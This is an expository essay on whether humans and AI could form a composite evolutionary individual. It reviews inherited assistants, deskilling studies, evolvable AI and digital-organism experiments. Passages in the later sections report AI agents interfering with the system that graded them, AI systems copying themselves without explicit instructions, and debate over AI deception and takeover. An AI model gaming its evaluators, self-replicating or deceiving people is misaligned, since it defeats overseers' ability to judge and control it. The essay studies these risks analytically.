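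Users do have personal material on those servers, including past conversations, settings and what companies call memory. The lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) write in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an AI system that remembers someone "is simply designed to read selected notes". Two users of the same assistant may therefore have very different notes, but the same model reads them. Only the notes and settings could vary between families in the way the proposal requires.

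The law gives people some control over this material. *Right to data portability*, from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), explains that people are entitled to obtain their personal data from an organisation and keep it for their own purposes. According to *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, an unsigned blog, the EU's right to move data between services covers what users provided and what a service observed about them, but not what the system inferred or generated. If that is right, an assistant's own conclusions about its user may fall outside the right, although they could be among the most useful things to pass on. A right to a copy of one's data also does not include the company's model or ownership of the assistant.

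Users can move the notes to another assistant, but the transfer is imprecise. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let users download their conversations. Google and Meta accept files of conversations from other services, while Anthropic's assistant, Claude, accepts a summary of the other assistant's memory. The user asks the old assistant to write out everything it has stored about them, then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information (Anthropic, *Import and export your memory from Claude*).

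The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the import feature "is a prompt", meaning a written request to a chatbot. The result depends on how completely the old assistant answers and on what the new one keeps. If each step preserved 80% of the relevant material, only 64% would remain after both. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work.

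These tools are designed for people switching assistants and are poorly suited to inheritance. According to the April 2026 version of Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users had to be at least 18 and could not use a supervised account, so a parent could not use the feature to pass an assistant's memory to a young child's account. It was also unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

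An adult son or daughter could paste a parent's notes into an assistant, but many of the notes would be wrong for the new user. The request Anthropic recommends covers the user's name, location, job and family. A version useful to the child would preserve the parent's ways of doing things without presenting facts about the parent as facts about the child. Selective Memory, a tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology that Tech and Social Cohesion describes, lets people choose which conversations to transfer and remove details from them. But it sorts conversations by sensitivity, not by whether they would help someone else.

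Companies also replace models much faster than people have children. Even a company that replaced its model only every two years would do so about 12 times in a 25-year human generation. NL Times' *Like a landlord upending your furniture* (2026) reports that developers and professionals have often lost months of tailored context when a platform retired a popular model. Even if a parent's notes survived every change, a new model could respond to them differently, so a child could inherit all of the notes and still have an assistant that behaved quite unlike the parent's.

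Some technical obstacles are shrinking. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) has developed a common format for moving conversations between services, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes a tool that runs on a user's own computer and turns archived conversations into background information for AI agents. DTI also worries that companies will go back to trapping users by holding on to their data.

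A family could avoid much of this dependence by running its own model. Willison has run one, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. A parent could copy such a model exactly, along with any notes and changes from further training, and no company could replace it without the family's consent. This is the closest equivalent in 2026 to the device Rainey imagined. But to keep the inheritance faithful, the family would also have to refuse new models, and after 25 years its assistant would be badly outdated.

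### Effects on the number of children

Faithful copying would have no evolutionary effect unless the differences between assistants also affected how many children people had. Rainey says that interactions with mobile devices already affect fitness, and he gives plausible reasons, such as their influence on health and choice of partners, but he cites no figures on births. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether AI assistants change how many children people have. Chatbots came into wide use only after late 2022, so nobody has yet spent all their reproductive years with one.

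A comparison of users with non-users would be hard to interpret, because the groups may also differ in age, education and income, which are all related to family size. Even a reliable result would not be enough to support the proposal. Suppose using AI caused people to have 10% fewer children. If a tendency to avoid AI were partly genetic, selection would favour that tendency, but selection would be acting on people, with AI as part of their environment.

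To test Rainey's idea, researchers would have to compare users whose assistants differed and find out whether those differences affected how many children the users had. They would also have to check whether the children's assistants kept the same differences until the children became parents. That would take at least a generation, and it could begin only once many families had started to hand their assistants down.

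## Shared AI systems that people depend on

Most people who use AI in 2026 share a system with millions of others and have little of their own to hand down. In a 2025 PNAS article, Rainey and Hochberg start from shared systems like these and ask whether people could become parts of a larger individual by depending on an AI system that has no offspring.

### A system that coordinates people

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of Rainey and Hochberg's article, in which they imagine a worldwide AI system. Its parts are scattered but work together, and it does not replicate. Nobody has to design it as a whole, because competition and economic pressure could favour whatever lasts, fits into existing institutions and coordinates people well. The system would advise people, mediate between them and learn from what they do. They think it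 would probably also change its own code in response.

Rainey and Hochberg already see the beginnings of this. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), AI systems influence people's choice of partner, their career opportunities and their access to education. People train AI, AI affects how they behave, and their behaviour provides material for more training. Suppose a dating service finds that people of similar age reply to each other more often, and so shows users fewer profiles of other ages. More couples of similar age then form, and the pattern looks even stronger the next time the company trains the system. Rainey and Hochberg also expect that people who rely on AI for memory, decisions and coordination will find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

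If this process went as far as it could, AI would handle information and coordinate what people remember, decide and do, while people would have children and provide energy and bodies. AI would then be what the article, as quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, calls "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual".

Rainey and Hochberg point out a flaw in their own comparison with the complex cell. The cell came from two lineages that were already replicating, whereas people built AI out of language, tools, institutions and computers. In this respect, they write, AI is more like agriculture or language. Both changed human evolution a great deal, but people did not become one individual with either.

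A single worldwide system would also have trouble with the first of the five tests, on variation, because if everybody belonged to the same composite, it would have no rivals. Its developers could improve it, or it could collapse, but natural selection could not favour it over anything else. Bownds, in his reading of the article, expects different cultures to take up AI in different ways, so that competition between cultures becomes faster competition between hybrids of culture and AI. That would provide variation, but the hybrids would share a weakness with the societies they grew out of, which compete and expand but seldom produce new societies.

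### Persistence without descent

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey is more careful about what such a system could do. It is the first of his three routes, which he calls "persistence without descent", and he thinks that today's large language models broadly fit it. He compares their retraining to Lamarckian inheritance, the old idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Each version succeeds the last, so there is a kind of lineage, but no version leaves more offspring than another.

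A system like this can still change which people have the most children. Suppose that everyone uses the same AI system to find a partner, and that half of the population readily follows its advice. These people have 2.1 children on average, and the others have 2.0. If children were always as ready to follow the advice as their parents, the advice-takers would make up 62% of the population after ten generations. People would have evolved, with the system acting only as part of their environment.

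A paper abstract carried by Neuroscience News predicts that everyday use of AI will speed up a recent trend towards smaller brains and affect selection on attention span, personality and susceptibility to mood disorders. It compares some of the possible effects to domestication, in which people changed animals partly by accident. The abstract also says that the direction and speed of evolution are hard to predict even for organisms kept under controlled conditions. These predictions are therefore best read as hypotheses, and none of them requires people and AI to become one individual.

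In Rainey's account, a shared AI system is like the wells in the bacterial experiments, which affected what evolved but did not evolve themselves. He therefore places systems without offspring "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality". With a shared system, every child gets the same model, whereas his 2023 proposal required each child to inherit a particular parent's model.

Rainey allows for one boundary case, in which people may reproduce only together with a particular AI system. An institution might enforce this, though he gives no example of one that has. People would still be what reproduces and varies, but their reproductive success would depend on staying connected to one lasting AI system. Rainey describes this as edging towards a transition.

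How close it comes depends on what counts as the composite. Imagine two AI systems, A and B, that begin with equal numbers of users. By law, people can have children only with users of the same system, and the children must use that system too. Couples who use A have 2.4 children on average, and couples who use B have 1.8. After five generations, about 81% of the population uses A.

Each system and all its users could be one composite. In that case neither composite has reproduced. One has grown and the other has shrunk, like two aspen clones on a hillside. But each person, together with their connection to A or B, could also be a composite. These smaller composites do have offspring, which resemble their parents because they use the same system.

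The second description fits Rainey's idea of a boundary case better, but it provides very little variation for selection to act on. There are only two kinds of connection, and only one remains once A has displaced B. A's developers may keep improving it after that, but they update it for everybody at once. For selection to keep shaping the combination, either new variants of the AI would have to keep arising and passing down particular families, as in the personal-device proposal, or the AI systems would need offspring of their own.

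### What people can do without AI

Rainey and Hochberg's argument also rests on growing dependence, and there is some evidence about that. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people, roughly one in seven people alive, use the company's products each week. This shows how widespread AI is, but people can use something every week and still be able to do without it, so researchers have to take AI away to find out whether people depend on it.

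*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 adults in the United States. Some participants worked through a series of problems with access to a chatbot that had the answers ready, while others worked alone. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve unaided.

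| Task | People in the analysis | Solved after losing AI | Solved by those who never had it | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that check by copying its answers, so more of the weaker participants may have stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the gap was less than half as large. The second trial is therefore the better guide for fractions.

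People who had lost the chatbot also skipped more of the final problems. In the first trial they skipped 20%, against 11% in the other group, and in the reading trial they skipped 8%, against 1%. In the second trial the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Wrong answers carried no penalty and did not affect pay, so skipping a problem suggests an unwillingness to try.

The drop was concentrated among people who had asked the chatbot for answers. In the second trial, they made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked only for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had the chatbot. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial as a whole, although the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

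Some of these people may have missed practice rather than lost a skill, since everyone in the other group had just worked through the earlier problems without help. But those who asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower than they had on the first test, while the people without AI stayed level, which counts against this explanation. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they do not know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours. They cite an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students also did worse after practising mathematics with a chatbot, though a tutor version that gave more guided help reduced the harm.

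Medicine offers evidence over longer periods. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

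The study was not a randomised trial, and other things changed at the same time. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors tired or hurried by the extra work might have missed more growths even if the software did not affect their skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, the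 rate hardly changed, going from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. The final rate did not differ significantly from the first in either group.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss of skill is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their performance without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss could therefore show up in the first study but not the second.

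The Norwegian data suggest that a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely for experienced doctors, though a smaller one remains possible. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, while the plausible range for the experienced Norwegians was 0.76 to 1.12. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven were gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

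Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so it cannot show much by itself, but it suggests that the effect on skill depends on how people use AI while they are learning.

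These studies provide good evidence that people can do worse immediately after losing AI, and mixed evidence that the effect lasts. They all measured skill or behaviour, not how many children people had, and it would be hard to link their results to reproductive success. Missing more polyps does not cause a doctor to have fewer children, and the median age of patients in the Norwegian trial was 59, when few people have more children.

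Being out of practice also doesn't pass the third test, because children can still learn fractions even if their parents have forgotten them. The more serious possibility is that a society stops teaching a skill, and eventually nobody is left who can teach it. The whole population would then depend on AI, even if its genes had not changed. Something like this has happened with older technologies.

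### Farming and writing

Most people's dependence on AI is trivial compared with their dependence on farming. Nearly everyone alive depends on farming, because hunting and gathering could not feed more than eight billion people, and few of them would know how to do it.

Farming also altered human genes. In most mammals, the ability to digest milk sugar fades after infancy, as it once did in nearly all people. Among peoples who kept dairy animals, mutations that preserve the ability into adulthood became common because those who had them got more nourishment from milk. This is a well-established case of the effect Rainey expects from persistent AI, in which something people create changes what selection favours and so makes their descendants biologically different.

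In one way, farmers with their crops and livestock were a better candidate for a new evolutionary individual than people with a shared AI system are. Crops and livestock reproduce, vary and evolve, and some have lost much of their independence. Maize, for example, can hardly spread its seeds without people because the kernels stay attached to the cob. Parents who saved seed could pass both their genes and their own strain of maize to their children, which is close to what Rainey proposed for personal AI.

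But people never came to depend on a particular strain the way maize depends on people. They traded seed with their neighbours, married into families that grew something else and switched crops. A young leaf-cutter queen, however, carries a piece of fungus from the nest where she was born when she leaves to found a colony. The ants and their fungus therefore stay together from one generation to the next, while human farmers and their crops have done so only loosely.

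Writing is closer to the role that Rainey and Hochberg give AI. It stores information outside people's heads and lets strangers coordinate, and governments have used it for some 5,000 years to keep track of taxes, land and laws. Modern states could not function without it. But the descent of writing does not match the descent of the people who use it. Someone whose parents could not read can learn in a few years from any competent teacher, in whatever script the school uses.

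AI might make people dependent much faster than farming did, since it responds to its user in a way that grain and Rainey's hammer do not. But the earlier cases lacked joint reproduction, not speed. People had thousands of years to become inseparable from grain, and they did, without any particular combination of people and grain having to reproduce as a unit.

In *The technosphere as a 'major transition'?*, Szerszynski reaches a similar view of technology in general. The technosphere is the worldwide system of technologies together with the people who run and rely on them. People find it increasingly hard to leave, and the technologies increasingly depend on shared networks for energy, manufacturing and invention. Szerszynski sees the pattern of earlier evolutionary transitions in this growing dependence. Even so, he does not regard the technosphere as an evolutionary individual, or as a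 population of stable cyborgs, because its living and non-living parts are always combining in new ways. He also notes that mitochondria lost the power to reproduce independently in the complex cell, whereas machines would gain that power if they became able to copy themselves.

### A shared mind

An evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. In Shi's terms, a cognitive individual has parts that together maintain and revise representations, internal states that stand for things and events and can guide thought and action. Many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones. Conversely, people and AI could come to think together very closely without ever having joint offspring.

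Shi sets out five levels of integration:

| Level | What it involves | Where things stand, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | A person could drop the AI without changing any standing habit of thought | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI organises or retrieves information, while the person sets the goals and judges the result | Common |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Over repeated use, each side's next step regularly depends on the other's | Emerging |
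| Partial informational integration | Shared records make future behaviour depend on a joint history | Possible with AI agents and some workflows |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly maintain and revise representations of events | Not established |

Only the last level would amount to a shared mind. Shi gives four signs of the processing it would need. Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant while arranging for her father to move into a care home. First, the woman and the assistant must influence each other. Her memory of a visit changes the assistant's record, and the record changes how she later remembers the visit. Second, what they have built up must outlast the conversation. Third, it must be available for different purposes, so that the same representation of the visit affects her plans, what she tells her brother and how she feels about the decision. Fourth,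 correcting an error in it must change how both of them deal with the matter afterwards.

Researchers could look for these signs by testing, for instance, whether using an assistant's record reorganises what a person recalls weeks later, and whether the change carries over to different kinds of tasks. Dependence would not be enough, since Shi counts satellite navigation as an external aid even for a driver who is lost without it. By the same reasoning, the colonoscopy and fraction studies would not be evidence of a shared mind even if the loss of skill had been large and permanent.

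Other philosophers require less. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that something outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind if it is reliably available and the person trusts it automatically. Some people's AI assistants may already meet that standard. Shi accepts that reliability and trust matter but does not think they are enough, and acknowledges that focusing on representations is a theoretical choice. Someone who thinks cognition consists mainly of bodily action in an environment would use a different standard.

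Shi's standard would be especially hard to meet for the worldwide system that Rainey and Hochberg imagine. Today's assistants keep separate notes on each user and do not normally share them with other users. If the woman and her assistant did come to share a memory of her father's move, they would form one small joint mind among many, and her neighbour would not be part of it. A single worldwide mind would need representations that very large numbers of people could all use and revise.

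Shi also asks that evidence of the strongest integration include ways of correcting errors that preserve "human authorship and control". On that definition, a composite in which AI coordinated and people supplied the energy and offspring could never be a cognitive individual, however much memory its parts shared. Human control may well be desirable, but that seems to be a separate question from whether the parts form a cognitive individual. It is hard to see why people and a machine could not jointly maintain a memory if the machine made the final decision about what went into it.

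## AI systems that reproduce on their own

Shared AI systems do not reproduce, whereas the bacterium that became the mitochondrion had been dividing, mutating and competing long before it entered another cell. The closest parallel to the complex cell would therefore be AI that already evolves on its own and later becomes tied to people. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* treats this as a separate route to a composite individual.

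*Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026) describes how such AI lineages might arise. Its authors are Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels, and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote the 1995 book that set out the major transitions. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". Neither of these outcomes, which his co-authors also fear, would be a merger. If AI replaced people, there would be no composite, and if it dominated them, each side could still reproduce without the other.

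### What makes AI evolvable

The article's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Some parts of this process are already common. Developers copy models, the copies come to differ in their parameters or training data, and people reuse the versions that work best. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes this as enough for evolution to happen. Spreadsheets also meet that standard, but Open Forum adds that an AI system can influence its own copying.

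Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more cautious about how far the process has gone, and name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. People still have to maintain the systems, and rules on deployment still limit open-ended evolution. The three researchers consider the ability to evolve towards ever greater complexity a more important milestone than human-level intelligence, because an organism needn't be clever to be dangerous. The rabies virus is far simpler than any mammal, yet it alters mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread.

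They see early signs of a major transition in new forms of heredity and in teams of AI agents that work as one unit. Open Forum replies that similar changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so these signs aren't enough to count AI as a major transition yet. It would count a symbiosis in which people and machines evolved together.

### Breeding and unplanned selection

The PNAS article distinguishes "breeder" settings, in which people choose what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, in which nobody sets a goal and the systems that get themselves copied most become the most common.

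Programmers routinely breed solutions to problems with genetic algorithms, which have been in use since the 1960s. These algorithms generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them again. A more recent system, Promptbreeder, does the same with the written instructions that people give to a language model.

The standard example of unplanned selection is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that lacked some of the instructions for copying and used those of neighbouring programs. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. The programs ran in a closed system on Ray's computer, but he didn't decide which of them should reproduce.

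Suppose a company tests 100 customer-service agents, copies the ten with the best ratings and deletes the rest. An agent is copied only if customers like it. If the agents could instead copy themselves onto any available computer, an agent that customers disliked could still become the most common by spreading quickly. Real cases may fall between these two. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators would need measurable thresholds to apply it.

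### Why AI could evolve quickly

Most new variation in animals comes from random mutation, and their genes don't record what they learn. AI systems need not have either limit. Developers can write what a model has learned into the parameters that its copies inherit, which is a form of Lamarckian inheritance. They can also store the learning in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model, or merge two models' parameters into one model. A language model could also search public code for a function it lacks and add it to itself. The PNAS article compares this to bacteria, which can acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of relying on a new mutation.

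*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. In the Darwinian version, individuals inherit a fixed behaviour, and selection changes how common each behaviour is. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the agent-directed version, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian, and agent-directed evolution is faster still.

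An example with invented numbers shows why inherited learning matters. Suppose individuals with the best behaviour multiply 10% faster than the rest. If they start as one in a million, they need about 145 generations to make up half the population, and if they start as one in a billion, they need about 217. Suppose instead that every individual learns enough to close a tenth of the gap between its own behaviour and the best one, and passes on the improvement. After 22 generations the whole population has closed 90% of the gap, even if no individual had the best behaviour at the start.

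In Lo and Zhao's model, testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, although the benefit levels off on hard problems. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, testing more variants makes the population adopt that behaviour sooner. The population's scores would still improve, so the mistake couldn't be detected from the scores alone.

These results are about a model, and fast progress by AI isn't necessarily evolution of AI. Lo and Zhao liken evolution to the way OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. OpenAI announced a proposed solution in September 2026, after about 10,000 agents had spent some 88 hours trying different approaches, sharing what they found and building on the promising results. The proof evolved in a loose sense, but the agents did not have to reproduce.

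### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the main disputed example of AI that has descendants. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) as a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite it as a technique "edging closer" to an ecosystem setting.

The system starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agents modify this code, including its tools and way of working, but the language model never changes.

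In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It is more likely to pick agents with high scores and agents with few working offspring. The parent examines the record of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. This modified copy, the child, then takes a coding test. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and discards it otherwise.

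Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two tests. On SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in existing software, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents used language models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The system did worse when every new agent had to descend from the latest one instead of from any agent in the archive. The archive lets the system keep building on mediocre agents, which can have excellent descendants.

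These agents come close to being a Darwinian population. They vary, some have more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit their parent's code with changes. But Zhang and colleagues chose both benchmarks and wrote the rule for picking parents, which the agents could not alter. The philosopher Boudry concludes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is breeding, and he is right. He slightly overstates the case in saying that people decide which agents to discard for poor performance, because the archive keeps every working agent and gives each some chance of becoming a parent. Still, the agents could reproduce only through the procedure that the researchers had written.

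Later systems have loosened some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), agents in the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which takes account of how productive an agent's whole family of descendants is. Both changes affect how new variants arise or which ones become parents. An agent that could obtain copies of itself without passing anyone's test would be a much clearer step towards unplanned selection.

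### The argument over domestication

In 2025, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich published *The Selfish Machine* in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In their abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian depending on how far intelligent agents direct it. They compare present AI to livestock, because people decide which systems to copy and prefer obedient ones. They agree that AI could be a grave danger if it ever went "feral" and reproduced without supervision.

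Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that this comparison assumes central control. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility while the platforms that use its model select for the ability to hold people's attention. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of farmers with different tastes produced the crop varieties of medieval Europe. He thinks such variety among breeders makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same selfish direction. If somebody breeds an AI to be addictive, he blames that person's intentions rather than blind evolution.

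But breeders can also produce traits that none of them wanted. Rye probably began as a weed in wheat fields. Farmers removed plants and seeds that looked wrong, so the rye that most resembled wheat left the most descendants. Although the farmers controlled what they sowed, they were selecting for weeds that were harder to spot. The results of selection by many people aren't necessarily safe, even though Boudry is right that it differs from blind selection.

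The three authors' other main objection is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, the very advantage that lets people control other species. Breeding cows to give more milk, by contrast, doesn't make them harder to keep in a field. Boudry replies that chess programs have far outstripped the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is a good answer to the idea that intelligence automatically brings a desire for power, but it is less reassuring about AI agents that carry out long tasks in the world, since a chess program only chooses moves on a board.

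The exchange continued in PNAS that summer. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but points out that people bred dogs well enough for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

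AI, though, might adapt to the judging faster than dogs did. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding or interfering with the system that graded them. The agents weren't reproducing, so this was not evolution. But a breeder who relied on such grades could end up copying the agents that were best at misleading the grader.

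Müller and colleagues also argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks that current models only appear to deceive. When a moth's disguise works, the moth's genes become more common. He sees no such feedback in a deployed language model, whose future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. If he is right, a human–AI partnership can't yet align the reproductive interests of its members, because the AI has none. His claim that there is no feedback is too strong for models in general, since developers keep and build on versions that score well, but it is reasonable for a single running copy.

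Müller and colleagues discuss how soon the danger might arrive, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it would allow unplanned evolution to begin. They also invoke the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious threats. Boudry replies that applying this principle has caused harm before, for example by holding back nuclear power while fossil fuels polluted the air. He still supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

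The two sides mainly disagree about how close AI is to unplanned evolution. Boudry better describes the Darwin Gödel Machine and most AI in 2026, which people still choose to copy. The self-copying experiments are a reason to doubt that this will last, but copies must also vary, pass on their variations and keep finding resources before selection can have much effect.

### Programs that join into larger units

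Even if AI lineages evolved, they might never merge with anything. Digital organisms, simple programs or patterns that copy themselves inside a computer, give some idea of when separate units join.

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first known experiments on self-reproduction in computers in 1953 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He thought that mutation and reproduction alone could not explain how life began, and that separate elements had to unite first. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) explains his method and repeats some of his experiments.

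Barricelli's organisms were whole numbers in a row of up to 512 cells. In each generation, a number moves as many places as its value, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. A 4 in cell 10 moves to cell 14. If cell 14 already holds another number, say −3, the 4 also makes a copy three places to the left of where it started, in cell 7, so one 4 becomes two. When different numbers land in the same cell, another rule determines whether they vanish or turn into a new number.

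A single number can only move, and it can multiply only when it encounters other numbers. Starting from random conditions, Barricelli obtained groups of different numbers that reproduced together as a pattern. He called these groups symbioorganisms. Some could repair damage, and some were parasites that reproduced only in the presence of a host pattern. Combining numbers also increased the possible variation, since ten elements with two possible forms each can make 1,024 combinations.

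Barricelli later had patterns competing for the same space play a simple game. The winner reproduced, and the patterns improved at the game. The whole pattern contained the strategy, so selection acted on the combination.

Barricelli's experiments are closer to an egalitarian transition than most later work, because the numbers in a pattern can be of different kinds. But the rules made each number depend on others from the beginning, so the experiments show that dependent parts can form a reproducing whole, but not that independent reproducers can become dependent. The patterns also tended to stop evolving. When the same rules applied everywhere, one simple pattern usually took over. Barricelli kept the patterns changing for longer by using different rules in different places.

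Ashford and colleagues again obtained repeating patterns that spread, in both one and two dimensions. They did not measure how well particular patterns survived or reproduced, and they only outlined an experiment on self-repair. They also describe 2024 research by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in which self-copying programs arose from random code through interaction alone. They note that most digital worlds in the tradition of Tierra give separate programs no way to form lasting partnerships. Many algorithms that programmers call "symbiotic" have partnerships only because the programmer built them in.

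The evidence is better for fraternal transitions. In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, Moreno and Ofria (2021) placed self-copying programs, which they called cells, on a grid with one per square. Each cell collected a resource and could use one unit of it to put a daughter cell on a neighbouring square, destroying any cell already there. The daughter could stay in its parent's group or start a new one. Cells could recognise members of their own group, send them messages and share resources with them.

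The researchers tried four sets of conditions. In two of them, cells in medium-sized, round groups collected more of the resource, and in the other two, every cell received the same amount. The researchers also varied whether groups could contain smaller groups. In all four, old groups first lost the ability to replace their cells and then the ability to collect the resource, which gave new groups room to grow.

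Cells in the middle of a group evolved to reproduce less than those at the edge. This makes sense for the group, because a cell in the middle can reproduce only by destroying another member, while one at the edge can take space from outsiders. Cells also gave more of the resource to members of their group than to unrelated neighbours, even when the members weren't their immediate relatives. Both results appeared under all four conditions, so they did not depend on the reward for medium-sized groups. In one strain, 15% of cell deaths were suicides.

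In another strain, new groups formed inside their parent group and replaced it from within. To test whether this was useful, Moreno and Ofria disabled the instruction that produced the new groups and ran 20 contests between the altered strain and the original, which won them all. In a different strain, the original won all 20 contests against a version that could not send messages and all 20 against one that could not share resources.

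These contests are unusually direct evidence for the fifth test, that selection has produced traits that serve the whole. Moreno and Ofria provided a scaffold, including the group labels and the ageing of groups, but unlike the researchers who worked with the red and green bacteria, they did not pick the winners. We can infer little about people and AI from this result, however, because every cell in a new group descends from one founder. No experiment of this kind appears to have joined two lineages that could each multiply alone and left neither able to do so.

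### What a merger would need

For people and an evolving AI lineage to become one individual, their reproductive success would have to rise and fall together. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that when their interests diverged, the partnership would need the methods other species use, such as policing, sanctions and partner choice.

Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution shows how partner choice might work with AI. Some copies of an AI lineage help people, which takes resources, while self-directed copies use all their resources to reproduce. Benefiting humanity as a whole doesn't give a lineage a competitive advantage, because rival lineages share the benefit. But copies of one AI model can all fail together, for example through a fault in their shared parameters or computers. If people then restore the helpful copies first, helping insures the lineage against such failures.

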